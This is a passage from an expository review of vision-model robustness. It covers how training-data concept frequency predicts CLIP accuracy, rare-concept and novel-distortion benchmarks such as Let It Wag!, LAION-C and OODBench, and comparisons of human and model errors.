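Concept frequencies have a long tail in all the collections, with more than two-thirds of concepts hardly ever appearing. Frequencies in different collections were correlated, with coefficients from 0.63 to 0.97. The same concepts therefore tend to be rare in each one, and switching to another web collection would not fill many of the gaps.

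The researchers then compared these counts with the accuracy of CLIP models. They grouped concepts by frequency, averaged the accuracy in each group, and found a log-linear relation. If $f$ is the number of training pictures of a concept, then roughly

$$\text{accuracy} = a + b\log_{10} f$$

Suppose that $b$, the gain in accuracy from each tenfold increase in training pictures, is 10 percentage points. A model that recognises a concept 30% of the time with 100 training pictures would need 1,000 pictures to reach 40%, 10,000 to reach 50% and 100,000 to reach 60%. The number of pictures needed grows exponentially with accuracy, hence the phrase "exponential data" in the paper's title. Models that find pictures from captions and models that generate pictures showed similar trends.

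Common concepts are also more likely to have training pictures that closely resemble the test pictures. To check whether this explained the trend, Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million pictures most similar to the test pictures from a collection of 200 million and tested a model trained on the rest. Its accuracy was considerably lower, but it still did better on more common concepts.

This does not rule out differences in difficulty between concepts. A dog is easy to tell from most other things, while recognising a worm snake means telling it apart from other snakes. The counts also do not distinguish between views. A collection with a million pictures of chairs may have very few taken from below.

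### The rarest concepts

Udandarao and colleagues built a test set, Let It Wag!, from 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog, the worm snake and the tropical kingbird. It contains about 130,000 web pictures spread evenly across the concepts. All 40 CLIP models they tested did worse on it than on ImageNet, by up to 20 percentage points, although ImageNet has more than three times as many categories.

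The gap was smaller for better models. Among larger models, each extra point on ImageNet was associated with about 1.58 extra points on Let It Wag!, so a model that scored 10 points higher on ImageNet would typically have a gap about 6 points smaller.

Comparing concepts cannot show that frequency itself causes the difference. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training*, came closer to an experiment by changing how often training showed each kind of picture. They sorted the training pictures into about 50,000 groups of similar images. Some groups contained more than a million pictures and others fewer than a thousand. If group $i$ contains $c_i$ pictures and each round of training uses $T$ pictures in total, the number drawn from that group is

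$$S_i = \frac{c_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_j c_j^{\alpha}}\,T$$

When $\alpha = 1$, this is ordinary random sampling, and a group of a million pictures supplies a thousand times as many pictures as a group of a thousand. When $\alpha = 0.2$, it supplies only about four times as many, because $1000^{0.2} \approx 4$. Small groups supply their share by repeating pictures. The table shows accuracy after short training runs.

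| $\alpha$ | Sampling | ImageNet | Let It Wag! |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | same number from every group | 38.5% | 19.5% |
| 0.2 | slightly more from large groups | 39.2% | 20.2% |
| 1 | ordinary random sampling | 33.8% | 13.4% |
| 2 | strongly favours large groups | 19.4% | 5.1% |

In a longer run, setting $\alpha$ to 0.2 raised accuracy on Let It Wag! from 36.2% to 46.5%, and on ImageNet from 66.2% to 69.2%. Both models had processed the same number of pictures in total. Accuracy on rare concepts therefore depends on how often they appear during training as well as on how many pictures of them exist. But because the method makes rare concepts appear more often during training, the gain is not evidence that the model generalises better from a few examples.

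*What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024) reports that CLIP is relatively robust to unbalanced data, and links this to factors such as learning from language and the amount of data. This is compatible with the log-linear relation, because CLIP may be less affected by imbalance than other models and still recognise common things best.

Combinations of familiar things can be rare too, such as a cow on a beach. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) measures this with pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two concepts occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

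$$\text{PMI}(x,y) = \log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

If 1% of captions mention cows and 2% mention beaches, both would appear by chance in 0.02% of captions. If the real figure is lower, the pair's pointwise mutual information (PMI) is negative. CLIP and larger models built on it were much less accurate for pairs with low PMI. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) extends the counting method to combinations that are absent from the training data.

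### Training on one distortion and testing on another

Distortions used to be easier to test than rare objects, because ImageNet consists mostly of clear photographs. Researchers who added noise to the test images could be fairly sure that a network trained on ImageNet had not seen such images.

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, compared people with three ImageNet-trained networks on 12 kinds of altered image, including blurred, noisy, low-contrast and rotated ones. People saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a mask, and chose from 16 categories. They did about as well as the networks when only the colours changed and better on everything else. The networks also developed strong biases as the images got worse, with ResNet-152, for example, labelling almost every very noisy image "bottle".

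The researchers then trained new networks on distorted images. Each network beat people on the distortion it had learned, but the training seldom helped with other distortions. The clearest case involved salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, and uniform noise, which changes every pixel by a random amount. The two look much alike to people, but networks trained on one were close to chance on the other.

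More variety in training did not solve the problem. One network was trained on eight kinds of image, including images with salt-and-pepper noise, and did well on all of them. It still got only about 11% right on images with uniform noise, which it had not been trained on. People scored about 46% on these images, and guessing would give 6.25%.

The later paper *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) qualifies this conclusion. It reports that networks trained on cropped, recoloured and blurred images did unusually well on uniform noise and low contrast. Training on some alterations can therefore help with others, though it is hard to predict which.

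### Larger training sets close the accuracy gap

The 2021 study tested 90 people and 52 models on 17 sets of images. Twelve were similar to those from 2018, and the others included sketches, silhouettes and pictures in the style of paintings. The best models now matched or beat people on most sets. Training set size made the biggest difference, and standard networks trained on 14 million to 940 million images did far better than those trained on ImageNet. EfficientNet-L2, which later had the smallest drop on unusual poses, was the most accurate. People again saw each image for only 200 milliseconds, so they might have done better with more time.

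The models still tended to fail on different images than people did. On the 12 sets where the best models were more accurate than people, more robust models did not make more humanlike errors. On the other five, including sketches, silhouettes and blurred images, error consistency with people rose with model accuracy. Some of that rise may be statistical, because the better models were also closer to human accuracy.

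The larger training sets also made the results harder to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues thought that CLIP's training data probably included few of their stranger distortions but more greyscale and low-contrast pictures than ImageNet does.

### Six distortions designed to be new

*LAION-C* tries to restore the original test for web-trained models. The standard set of distorted images, ImageNet-C (2019), uses changes such as noise, blur and fog. When the researchers searched LAION-400M, a web collection often used for training, for the names of these distortions, they easily found similar pictures. They therefore designed six distortions that should hardly ever occur on the web:

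- Mosaic replaces each tile of the image with another picture of a similar colour.
- Glitched shifts parts of the image sideways and separates its colours.
- Vertical lines redraws the image as short, bent line segments.
- Luminance checkerboard makes alternate squares much lighter or darker.
- Geometric shapes covers the image with circles, squares and stars.
- Stickers covers it with small pieces of other photographs.

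LAION-C applies six distortions, each at five levels, to 273 photographs in each of 16 categories, which gives $6 \times 5 \times 16 \times 273 = 131{,}040$ images. To check that these were new, the researchers compared a CLIP-trained network's responses to LAION pictures with its responses to LAION-C and ImageNet-C. On a standard measure of the distance between two sets of images, LAION-C was about 70 from LAION and ImageNet-C about 40. The LAION-C images therefore differ more from LAION as a whole, but LAION could still contain some similar images.

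Nineteen people took part, after practising on other distortions. Each person saw two of the six test distortions, so about six people saw each one. They looked at each image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose a category. The table compares them with three models, including EVA-G, which had the highest overall score. Guessing would be correct 6.25% of the time.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | EVA-G | GPT-4o (2024) | ResNet-50 |
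|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 48.8% | 42.8% | 28.0% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 70.8% | 65.1% | 20.8% |
| Vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 53.6% | 45.4% | 18.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 97.2% | 80.1% | 23.4% |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% | 54.2% | 21.2% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% | 36.5% | 7.0% |
| Average | 47.0% | 55.2% | 67.5% | 54.1% | 19.9% |

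Almost all of EVA-G's lead over the average person comes from the last three distortions, where the lead averaged 38 points. On the first three, it averaged less than 3 points.

Training may explain part of this difference. EVA models learn partly by filling in hidden patches of pictures, which resembles seeing past stickers and shapes. If so, a distortion can be absent from the web and still resemble part of a model's training. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because BEiT-v2 also learned from pictures with hidden patches, and it scored 43.8% on stickers but only 11.8% on geometric shapes.

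Stickers covered between 66% and 92% of the object, depending on the level, and the researchers suspect that some models also used the background to identify the category.

The researchers also trained one model on other photographs with the same six distortions, to check that the images contained enough information to identify the category. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers, so missing information alone does not explain the low scores before this training.

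### Images selected by other models' failures

*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary photographs of everyday scenes and streets. The researchers could not inspect the training data of most current models, so they used two older models, CLIP and BLIP-2, to find images that should be out-of-distribution.

For each object the original datasets list in a photograph, both models scored how well its name matched the picture. A model flagged the object if its score was below 0.05 or if another category scored higher. Lin and colleagues put objects flagged by one model in an easier group and those flagged by both in a harder group, with some human checking. The final set has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether an image contains a bicycle. Each question also appears in a negative form, so a model cannot do well by always answering yes.

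The table gives accuracy for five of the ten models tested. The study dates from 2026, but these models date from 2024 and early 2025. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Model | Not flagged | Flagged by one | Flagged by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.95% | 73.37% | 65.13% |
| Gemini | 91.12% | 71.78% | 63.54% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 92.73% | 68.65% | 66.26% |
| InternVL2.5 | 91.66% | 72.37% | 58.49% |
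| Qwen2.5-VL | 90.35% | 64.65% | 68.70% |

Asking models to reason step by step raised Gemini's accuracy in the hardest group to 73.45%, but lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on unflagged objects to 78.13%.

The large drops do not show that the images are rare. Lin and colleagues define an object as out-of-distribution if it has an unusual form or is not important to the scene. A cup at the edge of a photograph of a dog could qualify under the second condition, though such photographs are common. Small, half-hidden objects are difficult for any observer, even one who has seen them often.

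Selecting images that models fail on can produce the same pattern even when no image is rare. Suppose that 90% of images are easy and 10% are hard, and that both kinds are equally familiar. Two models are used to select images. Each fails on 5% of the easy images and 45% of the hard ones, and their failures are independent within each kind. Easy images that both models fail on then make up $0.9 \times 0.05^2 = 0.2\%$ of all images, and hard images that both fail on make up $0.1 \times 0.45^2 = 2.0\%$, so nine-tenths of the images that both fail on are hard. A third such model would score 94% on images that neither of the first two failed on, 80% on those that one failed on and 59% on those that both failed on.

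Lin and colleagues reply first that when they replaced CLIP and BLIP-2 with other models, accuracy on the selected images changed by no more than about 2 points for the four models they tested. The results therefore do not depend on CLIP's peculiarities, but different models can agree on which images are hard. Lin and colleagues also estimate that few image–name pairs selected by the same rules have a match in the training data of open models. This estimate is more relevant, but captions seldom mention things in the background, so pairs involving background objects would have few matches even if the objects were common.

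Researchers would still have to count similar images in the training data to show that the test images were rare, even if people with unlimited time answered nearly every question correctly.

### Measuring distance by human difficulty

Xu and colleagues' scale measures how far a distortion lowers human accuracy. When they applied it to the 2021 study's images, they found four groups of conditions. The reference group is about as easy as undistorted images. People lose some accuracy in the near group, lose much more in the far group, and perform at chance in the extreme group. Xu and colleagues exclude the extreme group from comparisons between people and models because the errors there are close to random.

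Difficulty explained the pattern of human errors better than the type of distortion did. People often confused the same categories under two distortions that looked very different but were equally hard, while they could confuse quite different categories under mild and severe versions of the same distortion.

But the scale can hide what is rare for a machine. People were not significantly less accurate on photographs rotated by 90 degrees than on undistorted ones, although the test had only four people per condition and could have missed a small effect. In the 2021 study, the same rotation reduced the accuracy of networks trained to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes by 50%. Photographs with controlled viewpoints, such as ObjectNet's, can also be easy for people but unfamiliar to a network. The table gives an example of each combination of human difficulty and training frequency.

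| | Easy for people | Hard for people |
|---|---|---|
| Common in training | a mug on a table | a heavily blurred photograph, for a web-trained model |
| Rare in training | an upside-down mug, for a network trained on ImageNet | a severe LAION-C mosaic |

Matching conditions by human difficulty changes which models look most like people. Xu and colleagues tested 31 models and measured error consistency and how often a model and a person chose the same wrong category. They divided the average of the two measures by the same average for pairs of people. For example, if agreement between people falls from 0.4 to 0.2 and agreement between a model and people falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the ratio stays at 0.5, so the model has not become less humanlike by this measure.

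In the near group, convolutional networks such as ResNet made more humanlike errors than vision transformers. In the far group, vision transformers made the more humanlike errors. Vision-language models such as CLIP ranked high in both groups, though no model agreed with people as well as people agreed with each other. Averaging over all levels of distortion would have hidden the reversal between convolutional networks and vision transformers.

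These rankings may partly reflect training data. The convolutional networks and most of the transformers had learned from ImageNet, while the vision-language models had learned from much larger collections that probably included blurred and low-contrast pictures.
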